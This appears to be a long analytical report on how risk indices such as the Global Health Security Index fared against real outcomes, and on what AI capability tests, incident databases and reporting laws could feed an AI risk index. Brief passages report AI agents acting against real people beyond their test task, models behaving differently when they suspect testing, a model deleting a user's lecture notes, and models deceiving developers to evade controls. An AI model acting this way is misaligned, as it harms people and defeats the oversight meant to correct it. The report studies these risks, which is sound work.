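COVID-19 gave the Global Health Security (GHS) Index an unusually early and severe test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the index in October 2019, about six weeks before the first suspected cases. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, using 140 questions and publicly available information. The average score was 40.2. The index's record matters here both as a comparison and because one of the first trial assessments of AI risk has since used it.

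In an encouraging early check, researchers at PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, compared the 2019 scores with ordinary causes of death. The group reports that the proportion of deaths due to communicable diseases fell by 4.8% for every 10-point rise in the score. But a good measure of wealth might have passed the same test, because infections cause a smaller share of deaths in rich countries.

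Before the pandemic, the United States and the United Kingdom ranked first and second on the Global Health Security Index. Yamey and Wenham pointed this out in *The U.S. and U.K. Were the Two Best Prepared Nations*, when they asked what had gone wrong. The table shows the top five countries and two others, with figures from *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020).

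| Country | Rank in 2019 | Score | Recorded COVID-19 deaths per million by 15 May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 260 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 77.9 | 495 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 75.6 | 326 |
| Australia | 4 | 75.5 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 75.3 | 145 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | 5 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 4 |

Abbey and colleagues ranked 36 OECD members on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, then averaged the four ranks. Countries the index rated better prepared tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.41 between the two rankings. In the averaged ranking, the United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th and the Netherlands last.

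This study became well known, but its measure of performance was itself a composite index built from poor data. New Zealand's recovery rate was 124%, which would mean that more people recovered than fell ill. The rates for the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain were all below 1%, although most patients in those countries survived. Presumably their governments counted recoveries differently or not at all. These four countries ranked in the bottom four places for recovery, which lowered their overall ranks.

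Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) did a more careful test in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*. They also examined the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts assess a country's preparedness on behalf of the World Health Organization (WHO). The two sets of scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but neither predicted fewer COVID-19 deaths. Both had weak positive correlations with deaths per million (0.31 and 0.37), so countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more recorded deaths.

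Once Haider and colleagues allowed for other differences between countries, neither score predicted deaths up to July 2020, but the share of people aged 65 or over did. Each additional percentage point in that share was associated with a death rate about 10% higher, so a country where 20% of people are 65 or over would have around 2.6 times the death rate of one where 10% are. The scores were hardly better at predicting how soon a country would find its first case. That depended mostly on how many travellers arrived from the affected Chinese cities, a form of exposure that preparedness scores do not measure.

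Many other researchers ran similar tests, and most found that the index had failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022). *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which looked at deaths. Seven linked higher scores to more deaths, three linked them to fewer, and three found no relation. One study is counted twice because it linked higher scores to more deaths early in the pandemic and to fewer after 2021.

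That study was probably Goldschmidt (2022), *The Global Health Security Index*, or one much like it. Goldschmidt followed the United Kingdom and the larger European Union countries. Early in the pandemic, their index scores correlated at 0.52 with deaths per head. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. The index had not changed, and the early figures may have mainly reflected where the virus arrived first.

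### Why the verdict depended on how deaths were counted

Recorded deaths are a flawed test of preparedness for two reasons. Good laboratories and death registration raise a country's preparedness score, but they also lead it to record more of its COVID-19 deaths. COVID-19 also killed mostly old people, who make up a larger share of the population in rich countries.

Researchers can avoid the first problem by using excess deaths, which are all the deaths in a period minus the number that would normally have occurred. They can deal with the second by allowing for age. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, did both for 183 countries. They took the COVID-19 death rate of each age group in the United States and worked out how many people would have died in another country at those rates. They then calculated:

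Comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected at US rates for each age group

A ratio of 2 means that a country lost twice as many people as it would have at American rates, given the ages of its population. Using any of 21 other countries as the reference gave nearly the same results.

A comparison of two hypothetical countries with equal populations shows how much these corrections can matter. One is rich and well prepared, with an older population, and records 75% of its COVID-19 deaths, while the other is poor and badly prepared, with a younger population, and records 10%.

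| Measure | Prepared country | Unprepared country | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded COVID-19 deaths | 11,250 | 1,000 | Unprepared |
| Excess deaths | 15,000 | 10,000 | Unprepared |
| Deaths expected from its age structure | 20,000 | 5,000 | |
| Comparative mortality ratio | 0.75 | 2.0 | Prepared |

The real data showed a similar pattern. Before adjusting for age, Ledesma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 between the GHS Index and the excess death rate, too weak to distinguish from chance. After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to do better. The relation persisted when they accounted for income per head. A score 20 points higher was associated with a ratio about 0.84 lower, a large difference given the world average of 1.79.

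However, the result depends on the source of the excess-death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues took theirs from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). When they repeated the analysis with estimates from the WHO and from *The Economist*, the relation disappeared. The estimates differ most for countries with scores below 40, where IHME's are generally two to three times the WHO's. Nearly all countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia lack the data to calculate excess deaths directly, so all three groups use statistical models to fill the gaps. If a model predicts more deaths where health systems are weak, comparing its estimates with an index of health systems partly tests the model's own assumptions.

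Ledesma and colleagues prefer IHME's figures because the others seem to rely more on officially recorded deaths, which are badly incomplete in poor countries. A survey in Zambia supports their reasoning, since it found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as official records did. But several members of Ledesma's team worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index, and their paper describes the protective relation as confirmed when it should have said "plausible", because two of the three data sources do not show it.

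A follow-up study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024), measured this under-recording. High-income countries recorded about 75% of their estimated COVID-19 deaths, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. After allowing for income, a country with a 10% higher GHS score recorded a 10.6% larger share of its deaths. After corrections for missing data and age, the same difference in score was associated with a 15.7% lower death rate in the first 100 days. The estimates of total deaths again came from IHME, so this isn't independent support for the earlier result, but it shows why the first studies could have got the sign of the relationship wrong.

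Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided the modelled estimates by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when they split the countries into advanced and emerging economies, the relation weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years. Relations are harder to detect in smaller groups, and few poor countries keep such records. Still, the most natural interpretation, which Jang and colleagues share, is that the index mostly reflects a country's general level of development.

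The index's separate parts show the same pattern. In the 2023 study, the "risk environment" category, which covers politics, infrastructure and social conditions, best predicted age-adjusted deaths. Its correlation with the mortality ratio was −0.59, and the correlation for one item within it, government effectiveness, was −0.60. The correlation for the health system category was only −0.29. The correlation for exercising emergency plans was −0.12, which could be due to chance. Drills could still be useful despite this result, because scorers who rely on public documents can see that a country held an exercise but may not learn how well it went.

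How much this damages the index depends on what the index was for. The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* replied to critics that the index's main finding was that no country was fully prepared. The 2023 study likewise describes the index as an inventory of resources and plans that was never meant to predict how countries would respond. That is a reasonable defence of the 140 questions but a weaker one of the ranking, because the index had placed the United States in a group labelled "most prepared", and most readers would take that to mean that the country would do better than others in a pandemic.

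The United States went on to have more than a million COVID-19 deaths (Nuzzo and Ledesma, 2023, *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly*). Even on the measure most favourable to the index, it ranked 41st of 57 high-income countries. Nuzzo and Ledesma call it a clear outlier among highly prepared countries. States followed different policies, early rules delayed testing, and officials gave conflicting advice. The country had laboratories and plans but did not use them well, which an index of capacities could not show in advance.

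The early claim that preparedness made things worse was almost certainly wrong. The index seems to have separated countries with strong institutions from those with weak ones, but not to have shown which of two similarly rich countries would lose more people. An AI index could easily have the same weakness, so its builders should test it within groups of countries with similar incomes. They should also expect the same recording problem, because a country that investigates AI-assisted attacks will appear to suffer more of them.

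### Tests against American disaster losses

Record-keeping varies less within one country, so disaster losses in the United States offer a cleaner test. *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues, 2017) compared five well-known American indices with disaster outcomes in the southeastern states. Two measured vulnerability and three measured resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from a disaster. If the indices worked, places rated high in vulnerability or low in resilience should have had worse outcomes.

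| Outcome | Indices that predicted it as expected |
|---|---|
| Property damage | 4 of 5 |
| Deaths | 3 of 5 |
| Official disaster declarations | 2 of 5 |

An official could therefore pick a respected index that had no useful relation to the harm in question. However, disaster declarations are an imperfect test. A governor has to request one and the president has to approve it, so declarations reflect politics and administrative skill as well as need.

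*How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models*, the 2019 study that set out the common designs of these indices, compared four models of social vulnerability with the effects of one event, Hurricane Sandy, which struck the northeastern United States in 2012. The study controlled for how badly each area had flooded to see what vulnerability added. The models did best at explaining how many people applied for housing assistance and poorly at explaining the value of lost property.

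This pattern makes sense because the models were designed to find people who would struggle. A family in a cheap rented flat may lose much less in dollars than the owner of a flooded mansion and still need help, while the owner may have insurance and somewhere else to stay. Applications for aid are therefore a fairer test of the models than property values, although some people in need never apply.

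Nobody can validate an AI risk index against "harm" in general. An index that identified which hospitals would have to turn patients away after a cyberattack might be useless for predicting financial losses from fraud. The builders of an index would need to name the outcome before choosing the indicators, and report how well the index predicted that outcome even if it predicted another one better.

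### When the scores themselves were altered

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies on how easy their rules made it to run a company. The minister who told Ravallion about changing a few laws to improve the country's rank was making real changes, but in the report's last years the problem was with the data.

In August 2020, the Bank suspended the report because of irregularities in two editions. Its review that December found that the data for four countries had been improperly changed. China ranked 78th in the 2018 edition but should have ranked 85th. Azerbaijan ranked 34th in the 2020 edition but should have ranked 28th. Correcting the data for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates barely changed their overall ranks.

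The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, published in September 2021, described how senior leaders put pressure on the team that calculated China's score. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. Staff looked at several ways of raising the score and changed some of the answers on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. Leaders named in the report denied acting improperly. The Bank ended *Doing Business* the same day it published the findings.

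The changes to China's data raised its score by less than one point out of 100 but moved it up seven places, because many countries had nearly equal scores. No audit of weights or correlations would have caught the changes, because the altered figures were believable. The underlying weakness was that the Bank depended on the goodwill and money of the governments it ranked.

An AI index could have the same conflict of interest if AI companies paid for it, or if a government scored its own preparedness. Publishing the answers to individual questions, along with a record of who changed them and why, would make tampering harder. The Bank's replacement index, Business Ready, began in 2024 and releases its underlying data so that others can recalculate the scores.

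### When a drought model withheld money from Malawi

The disagreement between indices that Garschagen and colleagues found can misdirect money, but so can a flaw in a single model, as happened during a drought in Malawi.

African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, sells drought insurance to governments through an affiliated company. Its software, Africa RiskView, follows the disaster formula closely. It estimates crop damage from satellite rainfall data, combines this with the number of households vulnerable to a bad harvest, and calculates how many people are affected. If the cost of helping them passes an agreed threshold, the insurer pays. This is meant to get money to a government quickly, without waiting for surveys or appeals.

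Malawi paid a $4.7 million premium for drought insurance covering the 2015–16 growing season. The rains failed, the government declared a national disaster in April 2016, and more than six million people needed food aid. The insurance model estimated that about 21,000 people were affected, too few to trigger a payment.

Investigators found that the model was based on the wrong varieties of maize. Many farmers had switched to varieties that ripen faster and need rain at different times, so the model rated a ruinous season as acceptable. African Risk Capacity corrected the error and agreed to pay $8.1 million. The insurance was meant to pay quickly, but the money arrived in January 2017, about nine months after the declaration.

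The problem was an outdated assumption about how people lived, not the rainfall data, and a payment depended automatically on that assumption. Assumptions about AI will go out of date faster than assumptions about maize. If an AI index ever triggers emergency funds, somebody should be able to overrule it when actual conditions clearly contradict the score.

### Types of failure

Each of these failures suggests a check that the builders of an AI index could make before anyone relied on it.

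| Type of failure | Case | Check for an AI index |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme events do not fit the model | Hurricane Mitch and the Disaster Risk Index | Try it on severe invented scenarios |
| The outcome measure is biased | Early COVID-19 studies of the GHS Index | Estimate how many incidents each country misses |
| The score mostly reflects development | The GHS Index within groups of similar economies | Compare countries with similar incomes |
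| The index predicts some harms but not others | Social vulnerability models after Hurricane Sandy | Name the harm in advance |
| Insiders alter the data | *Doing Business* | Publish the answers and log every change |
| An outdated assumption controls money | Drought insurance in Malawi | Check conditions locally before refusing funds |

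## Records of AI hazards and harms

Peduzzi and colleagues could estimate weights for their disaster index because they had maps of past floods and storms as well as death counts. Builders of an AI index would need measures of how dangerous AI systems are and records of losses to test them against. Many such measures exist, but they are hard to relate to harm, and public records of losses mostly cover what journalists have reported.

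### Capability tests

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. It is the obvious candidate for a hazard indicator because testers can repeat it on every new model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on such tests run since November 2023, in areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology.

Pauses and changes in testing can break up a long series of results. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It could resume most of its evaluations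 around the start of October. An agent with less internet access may score lower than an equally capable agent did before the change, so analysts would have to treat the earlier and later scores as separate series. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which makes scores harder to interpret. This problem is relevant to the findings in the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

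Even a clean test score has no fixed relation to danger. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the attack material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

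How much the removal improved safety depends on the attack. The table is based on the assumptions that each score is the chance of exploiting any one flaw and that every attempt is independent.

| What the attacker needs | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro as released | K3.1 Pro with attack material |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw, with one try | 33% | 81% | 91% |
| One flaw, with two tries | 56% | 96% | 99% |
| Five flaws in a row, with one try at each | 0.4% | 35% | 61% |

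Removing the material made almost no difference for an attacker who can try again, but it cut the chance of success by more than 40% for one who needs five successes in a row and might set off an alarm by failing. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, since a model that fails at a task once will often fail again. It still shows why whoever builds an index has to specify the attack first and should not enter a raw test score as the hazard value.

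### Models that anyone can download

Moonshot publishes its models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company's supervision or train it further, perhaps on material that Moonshot removed. The weights of K3.1 Pro were on the public site Hugging Face by early November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, published there, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would fill about 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has. A criminal group would need to rent or steal access to powerful servers, so not everyone who can download the weights can use the model.

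Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A sensible indicator of the freely available hazard is therefore the best score that any open model has achieved so far:

Open hazard today = highest score among all open models released up to today

This figure can only rise or stay level. Moonshot reports that a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so releasing K3.1 Pro at 81% did not change the maximum. Releasing the version with the attack material would have raised it to 90.5%. By removing that material, Moonshot avoided an increase of about five points in the score of the best model attackers could download, but it did not reduce the capability they already had.

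The maximum would be nearly the same for every country, so it would be useful for tracking change over time rather than for comparing countries. It could show when defences that were adequate a year earlier need to be reviewed.

### What AI companies disclose

Companies that run their own models can see how customers use them, and some publish what they find. In May 2026, for example, Google alleged that a group called Outsider Enterprise had used its Gemini model to build phishing sites for text-message scams. Such reports are better evidence of hazard than test scores because they describe what people tried to do. But the number of cases a company reports depends on how hard it looks, and criminals who run a downloaded model on their own servers leave no record with its developer. If criminals moved from hosted models to downloaded ones, reported misuse would fall even if total misuse did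 not.

Companies have also begun to disclose what their models do unprompted. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reports that OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting such behaviour in September 2026. OpenAI disclosed six cases at the time (also covered in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*) and four more in October. A new reporting procedure would produce a jump like these ten disclosures in about a month even if the models' behaviour had not changed. The October cases involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Because of such delays, the figures for any recent month are likely to be too low.

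### Persuasion in the laboratory and in daily use

Two 2026 studies show how large the gap can be between a dangerous AI ability and its effect. Both examine persuasion, which matters for the risk of political manipulation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to champion debaters. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

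| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after being coached with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, more than three times the 7 pence increase achieved by professional canvassers.

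*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 participants and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. A hazard indicator for manipulation would probably use results like these if it existed today. But participants in such studies are paid to sit through an argument, unlike most people who encounter one elsewhere.

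Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested stealth persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving participants four weeks to get used to it, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end, members of one of these groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

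| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert chatbot had few chances to discuss basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had been in any conversation that mentioned the subject. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested topics for conversation, but the share rose to only 60%.

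Lack of opportunity explains only part of the difference. If the covert chatbot had no effect on the 40% who never encountered the subject, its average effect on the others was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is a weaker argument than a whole conversation on the subject.

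The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a follow-up after about four and a half months, they could no longer detect an effect on donations.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Their evidence supports this for a chatbot that discreetly steers its own users on one policy. It is less informative about campaigns that contact voters openly through messaging apps, which need not wait for a chance to raise the subject. The experiment also could not distinguish a one-point shift from no shift, and a real shift of that size could decide a close election.

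Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that turning AI's persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies. That may be true, but nobody keeps a record of people whose minds AI has changed, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it isn't happening. An index should therefore pair each ability score with a measure of opportunity, such as how many voters receive political messages from AI systems and how long they spend reading them.

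### Three public records of incidents

The best-known public record of harm is the AI Incident Database, which covers alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part. Booth (2026) describes it in *TIME* as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Each incident gets a number, and by late September 2026 the numbers had reached 1697.

Entries are being added faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covered 101 new entries for August to October 2025, and Atherton's next roundup covered 108 for November 2025 to January 2026. The numbering implies 109 for February to April 2026, the period of the roundup after that. Another 148 were added from May to July.

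Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns that clusters in the latest batch partly reflect what the database's editors chose to research. After noticing manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton worked backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. That is roughly 500 times the world's average number of new entries per person. The batch also includes events from years earlier, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. For both reasons, the new entries do not show that harm rose by nearly half within a year.

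The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically searches the news for events that fit the OECD's definitions, and an AI system summarises and labels them. In November 2026 the monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. The hazards it lists include a forecast that AI may eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, Norway's restrictions on new data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. The incidents include Claude's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered.

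Some of the labels in the OECD monitor are unreliable. One entry's summary describes hackers in Hyderabad using AI agents, with "significant financial fraud" as the result, but the explanation for its label is that no harm has occurred yet. The monitor's total also fell, from 17,629 when its newest entry was from 14 September 2026 to 17,048 when its newest entry was from 16 September. Merging duplicates might explain the drop, but a ministry comparing the two totals would still find 581 fewer incidents.

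The third record takes its reports from the first. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how language models classify the AI Incident Database's reports under five schemes. The researchers have begun checking the results by comparing eight models with two expert reviewers. The tracker makes the reports easier to analyse, but a rise in fraud that appears in both the tracker and the original database is only one piece of evidence.

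An older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 329 of the 426 incidents in one category under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Deepfake video generators were the most common type of system. These harms may actually be the most frequent, but they are also easy for reporters to find and illustrate, whereas a hospital that pays a ransom after an AI-assisted hack has good reason not to disclose it.

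### Reporting duties

Legal duties to report could correct some of this bias. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. These include deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious damage to property or the environment. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, which gained the power to enforce the rule in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first enforcement requests in October 2026, to OpenAI and Anthropic, over break-ins by AI agents.

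California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A similar New York law, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

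These duties should reveal events that no journalist would learn about, but they have two drawbacks for a country index. First, developers file the reports rather than victims, and a developer may never find out that somebody used its model to attack a hospital abroad. Second, the reports are confidential. California plans to publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but these may not show where the harm occurred.

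### What disaster databases do differently

EM-DAT, the database behind many disaster indices, records an event only if it kills at least ten people, affects at least 100, leads to a declared state of emergency or prompts an appeal for international help. This threshold keeps out trivial events and gives users a fairly clear idea of what they are counting. It also leaves out small floods that together may do a great deal of damage.

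Under the Sendai Framework, a 2015 UN agreement on disaster risk, governments report losses rather than lists of events. The main loss indicators are deaths and missing people per 100,000 inhabitants, people directly affected per 100,000, direct economic loss as a share of national income, and damage to critical infrastructure, with disruptions to health and education services counted separately. The framework covers small and slow disasters as well as large, sudden ones.

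| Record | What it includes | Source | Latest count | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Mostly news reports | Numbers up to 1697 | Follows the press and the editors' research |
| OECD monitor | Actual or plausible harm from AI | Automated news search | About 18,935 | Includes forecasts and policy disputes |
| MIT AI Risk Repository tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database | Language models sort the reports | No separate set of incidents | Inherits the database's gaps |
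| EU reports | Serious incidents with the most capable models | Developers | Not public | Misses harm that developers cannot see |
| California reports | Critical safety incidents | Developers and the public | Not public | Very high threshold |
| EM-DAT | Disasters above its threshold | Aid agencies, insurers, press and others | More than 27,000 since 1900 | Misses small events |
| Sendai indicators | National losses from disasters | Governments | Totals, not events | Depends on each state's record-keeping |

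Very few entries in the AI Incident Database would meet EM-DAT's threshold. Without any threshold, however, the number of entries is almost meaningless as a measure of harm. In the batch from May to July, a graduation ceremony at which an AI system skipped and misread names and the reported failure of Google's earthquake alerts to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey in 2023 each count as one entry.

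The best arrangement would borrow from both disaster systems. Editors could keep recording every event, including small ones, but attach the Sendai quantities of deaths, people affected, money lost and days of service lost. A four-day outage of a hospital system would then count for more than a fake advertisement. Analysts could apply whatever severity threshold they needed, so editors would not have to set one in advance.

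### Counting incidents against use

A rising incident count does not show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because people are also using it more. If incidents double while the number of users quadruples, incidents per user fall by half.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 400 |
| Users | 100 million | 400 million |
| Recorded incidents per million users | 2 | 1 |

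The incident rate has halved, but the number of incidents has doubled. The rate helps a regulator judge whether the products are getting safer, but an emergency planner needs the total, because hospitals have to treat every victim regardless of how many other people used AI safely.

The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. Globaia, which keeps its own selection of incidents, cites Stanford University's AI Index for these figures. Chatbot use must have grown far more than the number of incidents, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. The annual counts also change after publication because the database keeps adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

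The choice of denominator can reverse the apparent trend in AI incidents. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. But that share would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about stock prices and new products. The natural denominator for robotaxis is distance driven, and for a hospital's diagnostic system it is the number of patients. For agents it might be hours of unsupervised work rather than users, since one user may run hundreds of agents. None of these suits the rarest harms, because an engineered epidemic could kill a million people and the rate per conversation would still be tiny.

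The share of incidents that anybody records makes matters worse:

Recorded incidents = use × incidents per unit of use × share recorded

Only the left-hand side is known exactly. In the next table, the numbers of recorded incidents stay at 200 and 400, as in the example, while the share of incidents that is recorded varies.

| Share recorded, year 1 and year 2 | Actual incidents | Actual incidents per million users |
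|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 2,000, then 4,000 | 20, then 10 |
| 10% and 20% | 2,000, then 2,000 | 20, then 5 |
| 10% and 5% | 2,000, then 8,000 | 20, then 20 |

The same record is consistent with a rate that fell by three quarters and with one that did not fall at all. The new legal duties could raise the share of incidents recorded, while newspapers could lower it, since they may stop covering voice-cloning scams once these are common. Builders of an index could estimate the share by surveying a random sample of hospitals or households about incidents and checking how many appear in the databases. Criminologists do this with victim surveys, which find many crimes that were never reported to the police. Until somebody does it for AI, differences in incident counts between countries will mainly reflect differences in press coverage.

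### Deciding what AI caused

AI's part in a harm is often disputed or hidden, whereas a flood is visible even if a death certificate is wrong. Lawyers allege that ChatGPT helped to plan a mass shooting at Florida State University, but an attacker that determined might have carried it out anyway. The deaths in the Turkish earthquake belong in the record of earthquakes. Estimating how many a working alert would have prevented is a separate and much harder task. The OECD monitor lists the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident in which AI played a direct part. Qantas was also moving the work to a contractor in India, so lower wages may explain some of the cuts.

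Records can also miss AI's role in a harm. For example, a nurse who clicks on a fraudulent link usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Climate scientists deal with a similar question by comparing the chance of a heatwave in today's climate, *P*₁, with its chance in a climate without human influence, *P*₀:

Attributable share = 1 − *P*₀ / *P*₁

Suppose that 2% of hospital staff fall for an ordinary phishing email and 3% fall for one written by AI. The share of successes attributable to AI is then 1 − 2/3, or one third. Of 300 successes from 10,000 AI-written emails, about 100 would not have happened without AI, although nobody could say which 100. If AI also let the criminals send 20,000 emails instead of 10,000, there would be 600 successes instead of 200, and the attributable share would rise to two thirds.

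The method needs a comparison without AI, which experiments can supply through control groups, as both persuasion studies did. Incident databases can't supply one because they contain only cases in which somebody suspected AI. Loss records should therefore have separate fields for whether AI was involved, how strong the evidence is, and how much of the harm AI added, although only the first could be filled in for most current entries.

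### Near misses

Because severe AI harm has been rare, near misses may be the most informative events on record. In aviation, American pilots have long been able to report close calls to a confidential system run by NASA in return for some protection from penalties. Public records of AI incidents also include near misses. Our World in Data (2026) describes the AI Incident Database's annual figures as incidents in which AI systems "caused or nearly caused harm". Legal reporting duties are narrower. Europe's definition requires actual harm, while California's includes one type of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

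Combining near misses and harms in one total would be misleading, because a company that looks harder will find more near misses. An index that scored each near miss as a loss would penalize openness and favor governments that never asked about them. The time between an event and its discovery would be a better indicator. OpenAI's two critical cases took months to be discovered, and cutting that delay to days would be a clear improvement even if the number of cases rose. Analysts could also use near misses to choose which attacks to plan for, much as engineers use a valve failure that caused no explosion to choose which accidents to plan for.

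### Harms that never register as events

Of the 148 entries that Atherton grouped by theme, only five concern jobs, pricing or the profiling of applicants. Slow economic harm produces no single event for a reporter to cover. When a company stops hiring junior staff, the people it would have hired are not identified, and when a radiologist gradually loses the ability to read scans unaided, there is no incident to report. The OECD monitor records layoffs and forecasts one at a time in an attempt to capture such trends, but a forecast is an opinion about the future, so a count that combines forecasts with frauds is not a measure of either.

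People may miss slow harm even when they are looking for it. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants in seven of the covert campaign's weeks and detected no effect in any of those weeks. The small shift appeared only in the final survey, which had more questions.

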